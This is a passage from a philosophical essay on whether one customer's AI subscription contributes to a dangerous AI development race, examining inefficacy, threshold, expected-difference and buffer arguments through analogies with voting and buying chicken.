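# Causal inefficacy and individual complicity in contributing to a technology race

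## The claim that one customer makes no difference

In moral philosophy, an inefficacy argument defends an act on the ground that the outcome would be just as bad without it. Philosophers developed the argument, and most of the replies to it, by thinking about voters in large elections, households that burn fossil fuel and shoppers who buy factory-farmed meat. The argument applies just as readily to people who pay for AI.

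Suppose a woman believes that the competition to build ever stronger AI could end in catastrophe. She also pays $20 a month to a frontier AI company, one of the few firms that build the most capable general AI models, because its chatbot helps her with her work. When a friend asks how she reconciles the two, she answers that the company has millions of other customers and will train its next model with or without her $20. If she cancelled, she says, she would lose a useful tool without slowing the competition.

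By 2023, OpenAI had put its model GPT-4 behind a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription, and people who feared advanced AI were asking on discussion forums whether they could defend paying for it. One participant thought the effect was negligible because ChatGPT was already so popular. Another imagined a minute chance that $60 a quarter would push a revenue figure past a round number and motivate an employee to work harder, and noted that even a minute chance matters when multiplied by the number of people who might ever live. Someone else planned to match the fee with a donation to AI safety research. Paying for a good effect meant to cancel a harm one contributes to is called offsetting.

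*Boycott OpenAI* (2024) describes a blogger's decision to cancel a subscription in protest at the company's ethics. The blogger conceded that a boycott of subscriptions would probably not influence OpenAI much, but hoped to discourage good researchers from joining it. One reader commented that a personal boycott generally hurts the user far more than the company, but acknowledged holding this belief strongly without justifying it there. Calls to boycott ChatGPT raised the question again in February 2026, as the forum thread *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* records. Some scientists are uneasy about these products too. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), 45 of 210 answers to one question raised ethical concerns. Many of them were about environmental damage, but distrust of the AI industry as a whole was also common.

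### The argument in premises

Budolfson gives an everyday version of the argument in *Consumer Ethics, Food Ethics, and Beyond*. A coffee shop opens on Thanksgiving. Its managers stay at home and force their employees to work for the minimum wage, under threat of losing hours. One customer's breakfast changes none of this, because the employees are already at work and the managers won't base next year's decision on a single order. So the customer may as well have the breakfast. Budolfson calls the claim that a single order makes no difference the Inefficacy Premise. The same argument can be made about an AI subscription.

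1. An act is wrong because of an outcome only if the outcome would have been better without that act.
2. The race to build stronger AI will go on just the same without this $20 a month.
3. So paying the $20 is not wrong on the ground that it feeds the race.

The conclusion is narrow, because the payment might still be wrong for some unrelated reason, for instance if the customer had promised her friends to cancel. But there is no other obvious objection to it that concerns the race itself. As Budolfson observes in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, the single choice in such cases also seems to violate nobody's rights. Nefsky (2018) points out in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact* that the argument casts doubt on more than a duty to abstain. If things will go exactly the same either way, it is hard to see how the danger gives the customer any reason to cancel, even a weak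 one that her convenience could outweigh.

The argument depends heavily on the words "just the same" in premise 2. An act makes a difference when the outcome would have been different without it, and people often conclude too quickly that theirs does not. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) lists some of the bad inferences. One goes from "the problem will still exist, whatever I do" to "what I do makes no difference", although many problems come in degrees. Another treats an effect as nothing because the problem is huge. Both are tempting here. The race will obviously continue without the customer, but that doesn't establish premise 2, because it could continue slightly slower or with slightly more care. She needs the much stronger claim that the pace and care will be no different, or not different enough to matter.

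She is certainly changing something, since the company's revenue is $20 higher. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, uses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's distinction between the stuff that individual acts add to, such as greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, and the outcome that people care about, such as the harm from a changing climate. Here the stuff is revenue and the outcome is danger. Premise 2 is about the danger, so the extra revenue alone does not refute it.

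A customer who pays $240 a year for a subscription may spend thousands of dollars over the time she keeps it, but those small payments need not have the influence of one large one. Nefsky likewise rejects adding up the 2,880 chickens that a vegetarian forgoes over sixty years, because a producer that reviews its sales each month faces a drop of only four at a time.

Premise 1 needs a repair. If a man points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger, but the hammer falls on an empty chamber, the outcome would have been no better without his act, yet the act was plainly wrong. Venkatesh uses a case of this kind to explain expected difference, which is calculated by multiplying the size of each possible effect of an act by its probability and adding the results. With one chamber in six loaded, the expected difference of pulling the trigger is a sixth of a death.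 Under the repaired premise, an act is wrong because of an outcome only if one could expect the outcome to be better without it. Premise 2 must then become the claim that the payment's expected difference is nil or negligible. That is harder to defend than the customer's first answer, because she now has to rule out small chances of large effects.

The threshold argument targets this weakness in premise 2. There may be a number of subscriptions at which one more changes a decision inside the company, and any customer might supply that one. Other considerations support premise 2. Slack between buyer and producer can absorb small changes in demand, some changes may be too small for anyone to notice, and substitution can fully offset a cancellation when someone else's contribution replaces the one withheld.

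Premise 1 has its own critics. In Nefsky, in *The Problem of Collective Impact*|

Nefsky opposes the argument but is often willing to grant premise 2. She thinks an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Many people who vote for a candidate believe that their ballot contributes a little to the win, without thinking it will decide the result. Nefsky holds that they are right, and that the same is true of consumers.

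Premise 1 also has defenders. According to *When is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), the strongest arguments that one person need not bother are equally reasons for a group of like-minded people not to bother, so the same verdict applies to the individual and the group. This helps the AI customer only if the like-minded group is too small to matter, and all the customers of a frontier company together could surely change what it does.

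Someone can also accept both premises but deny that they settle the matter, because the customer may still be complicit. Complicity is responsibility for one's connection to a wrong that another agent commits. In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) asks whether a person does wrong by buying from a phone company that uses factories with egregious labour standards. Katz notes that some philosophers think the purchase makes the buyer complicit even if it changes nothing, because she knowingly joins in. Applying this reply to AI requires the further premise that the company's racing is itself a wrong.

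### What a technology race is

A technology race is competition in which each developer moves faster, or takes less care, because it expects its rivals to do the same. Ordinary competition over price or quality need not work this way.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, is an early account of how competition can discourage caution. Careful development takes time and money, because a company has to test its systems, delay some releases and abandon some projects. If the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, every month of testing helps its rivals. Each company may then run more risk than it would like, because being careful alone would put it behind. This can happen even if the race has no end and companies are simply trying to stay ahead of one another indefinitely. Askell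 and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to cut corners weakens or disappears if being first brings little advantage, as in the many industries where latecomers do better.

People inside the companies now describe their own position in these terms. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, cites experts who think a company that did so would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither competed. The signatories know the pressure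 first-hand, but they also have some interest in believing that their employers have no choice.

The race is thus a collective outcome that no developer produces alone and perhaps none can end alone. In this respect, the customer's payment resembles a vote, a car journey or the purchase of a packet of chicken. Venkatesh describes such cases as ones where many people's actions together produce a morally significant outcome, though each action seems to make no difference to it. The AI case has this structure at two levels, because the customer is one of millions who fund a company and the company is one of several in the race. If the customer is excused because others would fund the company without her, the company can offer the same excuse, that its rivals would continue the race without it.

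The comparison has limits. Chickens come from many farms and emissions come from nearly everyone, whereas Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, counts only "a handful" of companies racing for market share and investors' cash. A subscriber pays one of these companies directly, not through a supermarket or wholesaler. Her money is therefore easier to trace, but that doesn't show that it changes anything at the company.

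These few companies also watch each other, so a change at one may alter what the others do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in that position. Paired participants chose each round between a Safe move that advanced them one step and an Unsafe move that advanced them one and a half. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the two preregistered hypotheses, players behaved no more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. An Unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round did predict an Unsafe move, raising the odds by roughly 80% in the fullest analysis. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks,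 though the statistical support for that was weaker.

This was an exploratory finding about 338 people in a game where the risk fell on the player alone, whereas an AI company's risks fall on everyone else too. If the finding carries over at all, a customer who leaves a company that is already behind might push it toward less care.

The largest difference is that animals are suffering on factory farms now, whereas the catastrophe that the customer fears may never come, and informed people disagree about how racing affects its likelihood. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all encourage developers to be careful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom can make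 AI's risks more acute, but also that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI.

If that is right, a payment to a careful company could even reduce the danger. But Amodei has a financial interest in selling subscriptions, and Karpf remarks that Anthropic is currently winning the race it warns about. Askell and colleagues also expected buyers to struggle to judge the safety of complex AI systems, much as airline passengers cannot evaluate aviation software. A customer may therefore be unsure whether her payment increases or reduces the danger, as well as by how much. Someone deciding whether to buy factory-farmed chicken is rarely unsure which way the effect goes.

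### Paying, using, working and investing

People who ask whether they should "support" an AI company often run together four acts that give the company different things.

A subscription gives the company revenue and gives its investors evidence that people will pay. The amount a customer pays can vary a lot for the same use. One commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* recommended paying per request through the company's API, which cost far less than the subscription for typical chat use.

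Free users pay nothing, and the company bears the cost of answering them, but they may still benefit it by supplying data or by becoming paying customers later. Another commenter had heard that OpenAI sometimes lost money on the requests it served, which might suggest that heavy free use is a kind of sabotage. Someone replied that OpenAI would not serve requests at a loss unless it gained from them in some other way, which seems the safer assumption.

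Employers usually choose and pay for the tools used at work. An employee who refuses to use one may not change the bill at all, but might have some say over which product the firm buys. One conversation about that choice can affect many subscriptions at once. A commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* suggested having a quick word with a boss who is vaguely thinking of buying a subscription for the team, and thought this more likely to be worth the trouble than a typical individual's cancellation.

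Investing gives a person a stake in the company's future profits. It also funds the company if the shares are newly issued, but the money for existing shares goes to their previous owner. Many people hold such a stake without having decided to. Someone who cancels a $20 subscription on principle may well own part of the same industry through a pension fund. In July 2026, Axios classified roughly 40% of the stock market as AI and reported that a record one-third of US wealth was in those shares.

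## Small chances of large effects: voting and the threshold argument

A customer who predicts that her $20 will change nothing is very probably right. But a prediction about the likeliest result doesn't settle the expected difference. If p is the probability of a possible effect and e is how much better or worse that effect would make things, then

expected difference = (p₁ × e₁) + (p₂ × e₂) + (p₃ × e₃) + …

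with one term for each effect the act might have. Often only one effect is worth considering and the sum reduces to a single multiplication, as it did with the revolver.

The multiplication is easy. Most of the disagreement is about p, and people have argued about it in great detail over voting.

### The chance of a decisive vote

In an election between two candidates, one more vote affects the result only if the other votes are tied or one short of a tie. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this small chance can still justify voting, because so many people would gain if it came about. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, turned the suggestion into a formula. The expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is ½ × B × d, where B is the benefit to the whole public if she wins and d is the chance that the vote is decisive.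 The half appears because she would have won a tie half the time anyway, for example on a coin toss. Barnett assumes a voter who gives everyone's interests equal weight, and concedes that a purely selfish person would hardly ever have reason to vote.

The size of the electorate matters less than one might expect, because a decisive vote is less likely in a larger country but affects more people. If the better candidate is worth b to the average citizen, then B is b multiplied by the number of citizens, N. If d is at least 1/N, the two Ns cancel and the vote is worth at least ½b. Voting is then worthwhile whenever the average citizen would gain more than twice what it costs the voter to vote. Barnett thinks elections often meet this condition. The US government raises about $10,000 per citizen each year, so a candidate who would spend it 5% more efficiently is worth $500 per citizen.

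Whether d is as high as 1/N is an empirical question. A week before the 2008 presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state polls to estimate how likely each state was to be both tied and necessary for a win in the Electoral College. The average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, but the chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, multiplied the higher figure by the $17.5 trillion that the federal government allocates over four years, which gives a voter influence over $1.75 million. That figure is generous, since rival candidates would spend most of the money on the same things. If one of them would spend it 5% better, the expected gain from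 an hour's effort is still $87,500, or about $44,000 after Barnett's halving.

This argument gives people in safe states much less reason to vote. Between 15 and 20 million Californians vote for president, but Gelman notes in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) that the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million. *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) points out that a voter can also decide her state without deciding the election, because the winner may not need that state.

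Many philosophers nevertheless relied on a figure thousands of orders of magnitude lower than any of these. It comes from a model in Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that treats each vote as the toss of a weighted coin. Jason Brennan (2011), in *Is There a Duty to Vote?*, applied the model to an election the size of the 2004 presidential race, with $10 trillion at stake and the better candidate ahead by 0.5%. He calculated that a vote for the better candidate was worth $1.45 × 10⁻²⁶⁴⁷.

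A lead makes a tie much less likely because, if each vote is modelled as a coin toss, the share of heads over a very long run of tosses will be extremely close to the coin's probability of heads. If the coin is exactly fair and there are half a million other voters, the chance of a tie is about 0.11%. If the coin has a 50.5% chance of landing for the favourite and 122 million people vote, her share will almost certainly fall between 50.4% and 50.6%, so a tie is practically impossible.

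Barnett objects that nobody knows the weight of the coin. The 50.5% comes from polls, which are often wrong by a point or more, but the model treats it as exact. It therefore gives the trailing candidate about the same chance of winning as a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row. Candidates this close behind win fairly often. Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, adds that in 1985 control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, with about 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote. Ord notes that if the weight could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the chance of a decisive vote goes back to roughly one divided by the number of voters.

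Jason Brennan defended the coin model in *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012) and complained that Gelman had never explained what was wrong with it. After reading Barnett, he accepted in *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020) that the model's estimates are too low.

Barnett also shows that d reaches 1/N on fairly weak assumptions. Suppose there are a million other voters, the underdog has at least a 10% chance of winning, and a favourite who falls short of a majority finishes within ten points of her rival at least half the time. Then there is at least a 5% chance that the favourite gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible totals. If a tie is at least as likely as any other total in the range, its probability is at least 5% divided by 50,000, or one in a million. Ord drops the assumption about narrow defeats and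 gets a lower bound of twice the underdog's chance divided by the number of voters, which is one in five million in this example.

Both arguments assume that results become steadily less likely the further they are from the forecast. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, describe realistic elections in which this fails. In one, pollsters may have missed a group of voters who are hard to survey. The favourite will get about 52% if the pollsters reached them and about 48% if they didn't, so a tie is less likely than either result. A late terrorist attack or the word of an influential guru could split the forecast in the same way. Liron and Enoch do not estimate how often this happens. A dip between two peaks in the forecast lowers the chance of a tie, but the peaks would have to be very narrow to bring that chance near Jason Brennan's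 figure.

On the higher estimates, Brennan argues, some people may have a duty not to vote. If a well-informed vote in New Mexico has an expected benefit of $50,000, a badly informed one can have an expected cost of $50,000. A high chance of making a difference is therefore no reason to act until one knows which result is better.

### From one threshold to many

An election has one threshold, at half the votes, while the market for chicken probably has many. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1980 that these thresholds are enough to answer the shopper who thinks it is pointless for her to give up chicken. Most people who give it up will not change how many birds the industry raises. But if enough people give it up, the industry will shrink, so there must be points at which one more person giving it up causes the industry to raise fewer birds.

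Norcross (2004) gives a numerical example of this in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*. Suppose that for every 10,000 people who give up chicken, the industry raises 250,000 fewer birds a year. Someone who gives it up has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the whole reduction. Multiplying the two gives 25 chickens a year, which is what each of the 10,000 used to eat. Her expected effect is therefore the same as if she were certain to spare the chickens she would have eaten.

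That the answer matches her own consumption so neatly may look like a trick of the numbers. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why it isn't. A butcher doesn't telephone the farm each time somebody buys a chicken, but he does keep an eye on sales. Perhaps chickens come in crates of 25, and he orders another crate whenever he has sold 25. The reasoning doesn't depend on that number:

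1. There is some number T such that every Tth purchase, more or less, triggers a new order.
2. Each order is for about T chickens. A butcher who regularly ordered fewer would run out, and one who ordered more would be left with rotting stock.
3. A buyer who has no idea how close sales are to the next order has a 1 in T chance of triggering one.
4. So the expected effect of her purchase is 1/T × T, which is one chicken.

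T cancels here, as N did in the voting case. She doesn't need to know whether the butcher orders by the crate or by the lorryload, because an order ten times larger is ten times less likely to depend on her purchase. The average effect of a purchase, which is the number of extra chickens raised divided by the number bought, is also one. Her expected marginal effect therefore equals the average effect, even though the actual marginal effect of most purchases is zero.

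Kagan then corrects a detail. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on whether the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, not on the customer's place in line. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken that day, any one of them could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people do, none of them could have, not even the 50th, because 66 purchases would still have led to two crates. For someone who can't predict the total, the chance that it is an exact multiple of 25 is again 1 in 25.

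Step 3 is the weak point. Kagan imagines a shopper who gets a call with reliable information that the butcher orders chickens in 25s and that exactly 66 other people will buy one today. The shopper then knows that one more purchase will not affect the order. Kagan accepts that the expected harm is then zero and that someone who cares only about results has no objection to the purchase, leaving aside its influence on other shoppers.

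The buyer can know T, as long as she doesn't know how close the total is to it. She can also have a rough idea of the total. If the butcher orders in 25s and sales vary by a few hundred from day to day, every remainder after dividing the total by 25 is about equally likely, and her chance of crossing a threshold is close to 1 in 25. If he ordered in 10,000s and sales hardly varied, she could be almost sure that she was far from a threshold. Budolfson thinks that slack in real supply chains often puts shoppers in roughly that position. By contrast, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) argues that people who are considering giving up meat for moral reasons should be quite unsure how many others are about to do the same, and so unsure how far away the thresholds are.

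Kagan also stipulates that a chicken suffers more than a diner enjoys eating it. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, show how much such comparisons matter. They adapt Norcross's story of a restaurant whose chocolate mousse gets its flavour from a chemical that can be obtained only by torturing puppies. The manager tortures one puppy for every ten orders, so a customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a puppy to be tortured. Going by expected difference, she should order a vegan chocolate bar instead only if the puppy's suffering outweighs ten times the extra pleasure the mousse would give her.

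That comparison is easy with a puppy and a pudding. But Aylsworth and Pham conclude that the threshold argument cannot tell people in general what to do about collective harms, because the answer changes with the chances and the values. Harris and Galvin (2012), in *'Pass the Cocoamone, Please'*, discuss the related worry that utilitarians should be "opportunistic carnivores", who eat meat whenever abstaining would prevent no pain. This dependence on circumstances is a problem for anyone who wants a blanket prohibition, but much less of one for a person making a particular decision, who can try to estimate the chance and the harm.

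### An invented AI company

Suppose an AI company counts its subscribers at the end of each year. For every 100,000 subscribers, it commits to one more block of computing power, and each block lets it release its next model a day earlier. No company is known to work this way, and the figures are chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

A customer who pays $240 a year doesn't know how the final count will compare with the nearest multiple of 100,000. Her subscription has a 1 in 100,000 chance of adding a block, which would bring the model forward by a day, or 86,400 seconds. In expectation, it brings the model forward by 0.86 seconds. If the company has 10 million subscribers, together they bring it forward by 100 days, and 100 days divided by 10 million is also 0.86 seconds. So her answer to her friend was wrong, at least as a claim about expected difference, because in expectation she contributes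 a full share of the subscribers' combined effect on the race.

That share may still be too small to matter. The threshold argument lets her replace "nothing" with the average effect, but she still needs to know how bad that effect is. Her cancellation has an expected value of $10 if a day's delay would be worth $1 million to the world, and $10,000 if it would be worth $1 billion. She has to weigh that against what the chatbot is worth to her beyond the $240 she pays. And if paying a careful company reduces the danger, the same calculation counts in favour of subscribing.

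Published figures could do for her what the Friends of Chicken Consumption did for the shopper. If she learned that the final count would be about 10,050,000, give or take a few thousand, she could be confident that her subscription added nothing. If the estimate were 10,000,000, give or take 5,000, her chance of adding a block would be about 1 in 10,000, ten times the 1 in 100,000 she had assumed, which is an average over all such possibilities. Better information could therefore excuse a customer or make her responsible for more.

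T cancels out only if the company's response is roughly proportional to the number of subscribers. If it bought only half a block for every 100,000 subscribers and bought the other half with investors' money regardless of how many people subscribed, her expected effect would be halved too. Kagan can rule out such cases for the butcher because unsold chickens rot. An AI company willing to lose money for years to stay ahead is under less pressure to match its purchases to its sales.

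### Whether very small chances count

All this assumes that even a very small chance of a large enough effect is worth acting on, which many people find hard to believe. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord 2014) holds that although a vote could decide a large election, the probability is too low for a rational voter to treat it as a major reason to vote. Barnett admits that he is sometimes inclined to think that something with odds of one in a hundred million is just not going to happen.

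Multiplying small chances by large effects is also suspect on independent grounds. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises his victim a fantastic reward tomorrow in return for his wallet. However small the chance that the mugger is honest, he can name a reward large enough to outweigh it. If multiplying the chance by the reward always settles what to do, the victim should hand over the wallet. The forum user who worried about motivating an OpenAI employee reasoned in much the same way.

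One could avoid this by treating every chance below some level as zero. Parfit, whom Barnett quotes, replies with the example of engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. A nuclear reactor has many components, and each might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on any given day. With enough reactors, the risks these engineers ignored would soon lead to a disaster. Parfit concludes that when the stakes are very high, "no chance, however small, should be ignored."

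The analogy with voting isn't perfect. The engineers are responsible for all the components, so their combined risk is a near-certain catastrophe, while a voter takes part in a few dozen elections and will almost certainly decide none of them. She could agree with Parfit about reactors, because engineers should consider their risks together, and still ignore her chance of deciding an election. But then she has to say which risks belong together, and that is hard to do without being arbitrary. For example, a customer who pays monthly might face twelve chances that each fall below the cut-off, while one who pays yearly faces a single chance above it. It would be odd if only the first could ignore the danger, just because of how the company bills them.

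A cut-off also creates a problem when many people apply it. If each of the invented company's 10 million customers is allowed to treat a 1 in 100,000 chance as zero, they are all allowed to ignore an effect they are certain to have together. Barnett also argues, more modestly, that even someone who thinks it rational to ignore tiny chances should stop saying that the expected value of a vote is negligible, because it often isn't.

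Gelman objects to lumping small probabilities together. When the stakes are large, a decision can easily depend on whether a chance is one in a million or one in a billion, even though the two feel much the same. Norcross's 1 in 10,000 is not especially small. People fasten their seat belts for trips where the chance of a fatal crash is well below one in a million, and nobody thinks them irrational.

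The evidence behind a probability matters at least as much as its size. The estimate of 1 in 60 million rests on polls and the record of past elections, and Kagan's 1 in T rests on a plausible account of how a butcher places orders. Nothing comparable supports the mugger's promise or the forum user's worry about $60 a quarter. The same $60 could instead help pay for another safety test, and there is no evidence about which outcome is more likely.

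## Slack between the buyer and the producer

Kagan's butcher orders about as many chickens as he sells, because unsold chickens rot. A seller who can cheaply keep far more stock than he needs might not adjust his orders unless his sales change a great deal. Philosophers use the word "buffer" for slack that absorbs small changes in demand before they reach the producer. The best-known objection to the threshold argument relies on buffers.

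*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (Budolfson, 2018) explains the objection with the example of Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement with the slogan "HOORAY FOR CONSEQUENTIALISM!" The shirts cost him almost nothing to make. He prints 20,000 at the start of every month, and at the end his neighbour buys the leftovers cheaply and burns them in a stove. For years Richard has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 shirts a month. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next.

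So Richard does have a threshold. In a month with exactly 18,001 sales, any one buyer could have prevented 5,000 shirts from being made by not buying. But a customer who knows how the business works can be almost certain that this month's sales will not be exactly 18,001.

### How unlikely the threshold is

Budolfson says only that the chance is dramatically lower than 1 in 5,000. To put a number on it, suppose that other people's purchases follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, which puts about 95% of months between 14,000 and 16,000. One more purchase matters only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt, and 18,000 is six standard deviations above the average. The chance is

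1/(500 × √(2π)) × e^(−6²/2) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplied by 5,000 shirts, this gives an expected effect of 0.00000006 of a shirt. It would take about 16 million such purchases to add a single shirt in expectation.

A second customer knows only that Richard prints another 5,000 shirts for every 5,000 he sells, not how close he is to the next increase. She has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, so her expected effect is one shirt. The two customers buy the same thing from Richard, but their expected effects differ because they know different things about him.

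The figure of 1 in 80 billion is less reliable than it looks because the bell curve, like the coin model of voting, treats a forecast as exact. Something unusual could change sales, such as a celebrity wearing one of the shirts on television. If the customer allows a 1% chance of such an event, with sales then landing anywhere between 10,000 and 30,000, her chance of triggering the extra printing rises to about 1 in 2 million. That is 40,000 times higher, so nearly all of her chance comes from the small doubt about the forecast. Her expected effect is still only 1/400 of a shirt, so Budolfson's example still works.

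### The argument Budolfson rejects

Budolfson thinks that Singer, Norcross and Kagan all rely on an argument of this form:

1. Some number of other people, within a large range of n, will do the same thing, and n such acts would together have effect E.
2. The person deciding doesn't know how many others will do it.
3. So the expected effect of her act is E/n.

Budolfson calls this argument invalid because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. Richard's well-informed customer doesn't know how many shirts he will sell this month, but she knows it almost certainly won't be 18,000. One could repair the argument by adding the premise that she has no other relevant evidence. Budolfson replies that people generally do have such evidence, so this added premise is false.

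Kagan had already accepted that a purchase has no expected effect if the shopper knows it won't reach a threshold. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether real shoppers know as much as Richard's customer.

Budolfson thinks they know enough. Wholesalers and supermarkets always have some meat that goes out of date, which they sell for dog food or animal feed. This surplus acts as a buffer, and it doesn't have to be large. As long as every stage is sure to have a buffer, Budolfson argues, the chance that the effect of a single purchase gets past all of them soon becomes "nearly infinitesimal".

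Even a purchase that affected the price ranchers receive might change production very little. Suppose one shopper's beef purchase somehow raised the price ranchers get for cattle at the feedlot by a cent. Ranchers tend to raise as many animals as their land and budget allow and accept whatever profit results. In a bad year, many feed the herd less. Those who lease public land usually graze as many cattle as their permits allow. A cent would therefore add far fewer cattle than the threshold argument requires, because the argument works only if the effect grows in proportion as the chance of causing it shrinks.

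Budolfson makes the same point about a household that switches off its lights, since the change is lost in rounding when a power company adds up its meters. This example is weaker because grid operators have to match generation to use continuously, which leaves little room for unused electricity to build up. A saving can be too small to measure even if no buffer has absorbed it.

In *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, Michaelson describes two extremes in how producers respond to demand. Chicken Demon is a global monopoly whose owner has endless money and loves torturing chickens. He raises as many as he can and sells the carcasses as a by-product, so buying one does no further harm. Chicken Angel raises one more chicken each time somebody orders one. Michaelson suspects that the meat industry is closer to the Demon than people expect. An AI company would also be in the Demon's position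 if its backers would pay for its next model regardless of sales.

Budolfson argues from cases like this that, if only results matter, factory farms could make it acceptable to buy their meat by raising more animals and wasting more of them. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to look for objections to the purchase that don't depend on its effects.

Slack can also reduce an expected effect without coming close to eliminating it. Michaelson imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens on any day when he has sold 23, and whose sales to other customers match the total of two twelve-sided dice. One more purchase triggers the order only if the other customers buy exactly 22 chickens, which has a 1 in 48 chance. The expected effect of the purchase is therefore 25/48, or just over half a chicken, though Michaelson concludes that it does far less expected harm than killing a chicken.

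### Moving a threshold without removing it

Hedden replies in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers spread the thresholds out but do not remove them. Wider spacing alone does not undermine the threshold argument, because T cancels out however large it is. Buffers lower the expected effect for a person who knows roughly where the thresholds are and roughly how much everyone else will buy. Budolfson provides both facts in his T-shirt story. Hedden reports having no idea, even roughly, how many chickens the world eats in a year, and doubts that industry experts could say where the thresholds are.

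Hedden also thinks the evidence about ranchers covers too short a period. Ranchers may well raise the same number of cattle next year whatever happens to the price. But lower profits leave them with less to spend the year after, discourage newcomers and may persuade a few ranchers to keep sheep for wool instead. A single purchase is very unlikely to change any of these decisions, but that is consistent with the threshold argument.

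Hedden acknowledges in a footnote that the appeal to ignorance has a gap. A customer who knows neither the thresholds nor the level of demand might still expect them to be far apart, because the seller has arranged things that way. Richard may print so many shirts precisely so that he never comes close to running out. Hedden sees little reason to expect this of chicken, which comes from a large and changing number of independent producers who neither control world output nor care much about it. This answer is less convincing for AI, where there are only a few large companies, and one that secured computing power well ahead of demand could be much like Richard.

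### How shops and farms manage their stock

In *Against Inefficacy Objections*, McMullen and Halteman (2018), an economist and a philosopher, argue that Budolfson has misread what shoppers can infer from waste. An egg producer may refill a local warehouse only when it is nearly empty, which is an ordinary threshold with T equal to a warehouse of eggs. Or a shop may throw away some chicken every week because tracking it more closely would cost more than the chicken is worth. That waste stays the same whether the shop sells one chicken more or one fewer, so it does not absorb the change in sales.

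Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, illustrate this with two invented grocers. Frugalmart orders the number of chickens it expects to sell next month, and ProdigalCo orders that number plus a thousand. ProdigalCo wastes far more, but its orders rise and fall with its sales just as Frugalmart's do. By the same reasoning, Richard's customers make no difference because he prints 20,000 shirts whether he sells 14,000 or 16,000, not because he burns some of them.

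Budolfson adds in a footnote that the shirts fall apart after a month, and his example depends heavily on that detail. If the shirts lasted, and Richard restocked to 20,000 each month, he would print exactly one new shirt for every shirt he sold. McMullen and Halteman make a similar point about groceries. A shopper who leaves a chicken on the shelf may not change today's order, but the grocer has one more in stock when the next order is due. Shopping differs from voting in this respect, because surplus votes don't carry over to the next election.

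McMullen and Halteman also doubt that the meat industry can be very insensitive to changes in demand and stay profitable. Supermarket checkouts record each sale and reorder automatically. Profit margins are thin, and a company that regularly sold broilers to dog-food makers at a loss would go out of business. They agree that most farms keep their barns full whatever the price. The response to a drop in demand comes from the weakest farms, which might leave the industry, lose a contract or receive their next flock late, usually within six months to a year.

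They offer a figure for T. A large American grower raises about 329,000 chickens a year, or roughly 900 a day. If the smallest adjustment a distributor can make is to delay one delivery by a day, a purchase has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds. But they get this chance by assuming, rather than measuring, that the chance falls as the effect grows, and Budolfson disputes that assumption.

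### What happens to output when buyers leave

Economists have estimated how many shoppers together affect the number of chickens produced, but they have not measured the effect of a single shopper. When people give up chicken, its price falls, so farmers produce less and the remaining customers buy more. The net effect depends on how strongly farmers and these customers respond to the lower price.

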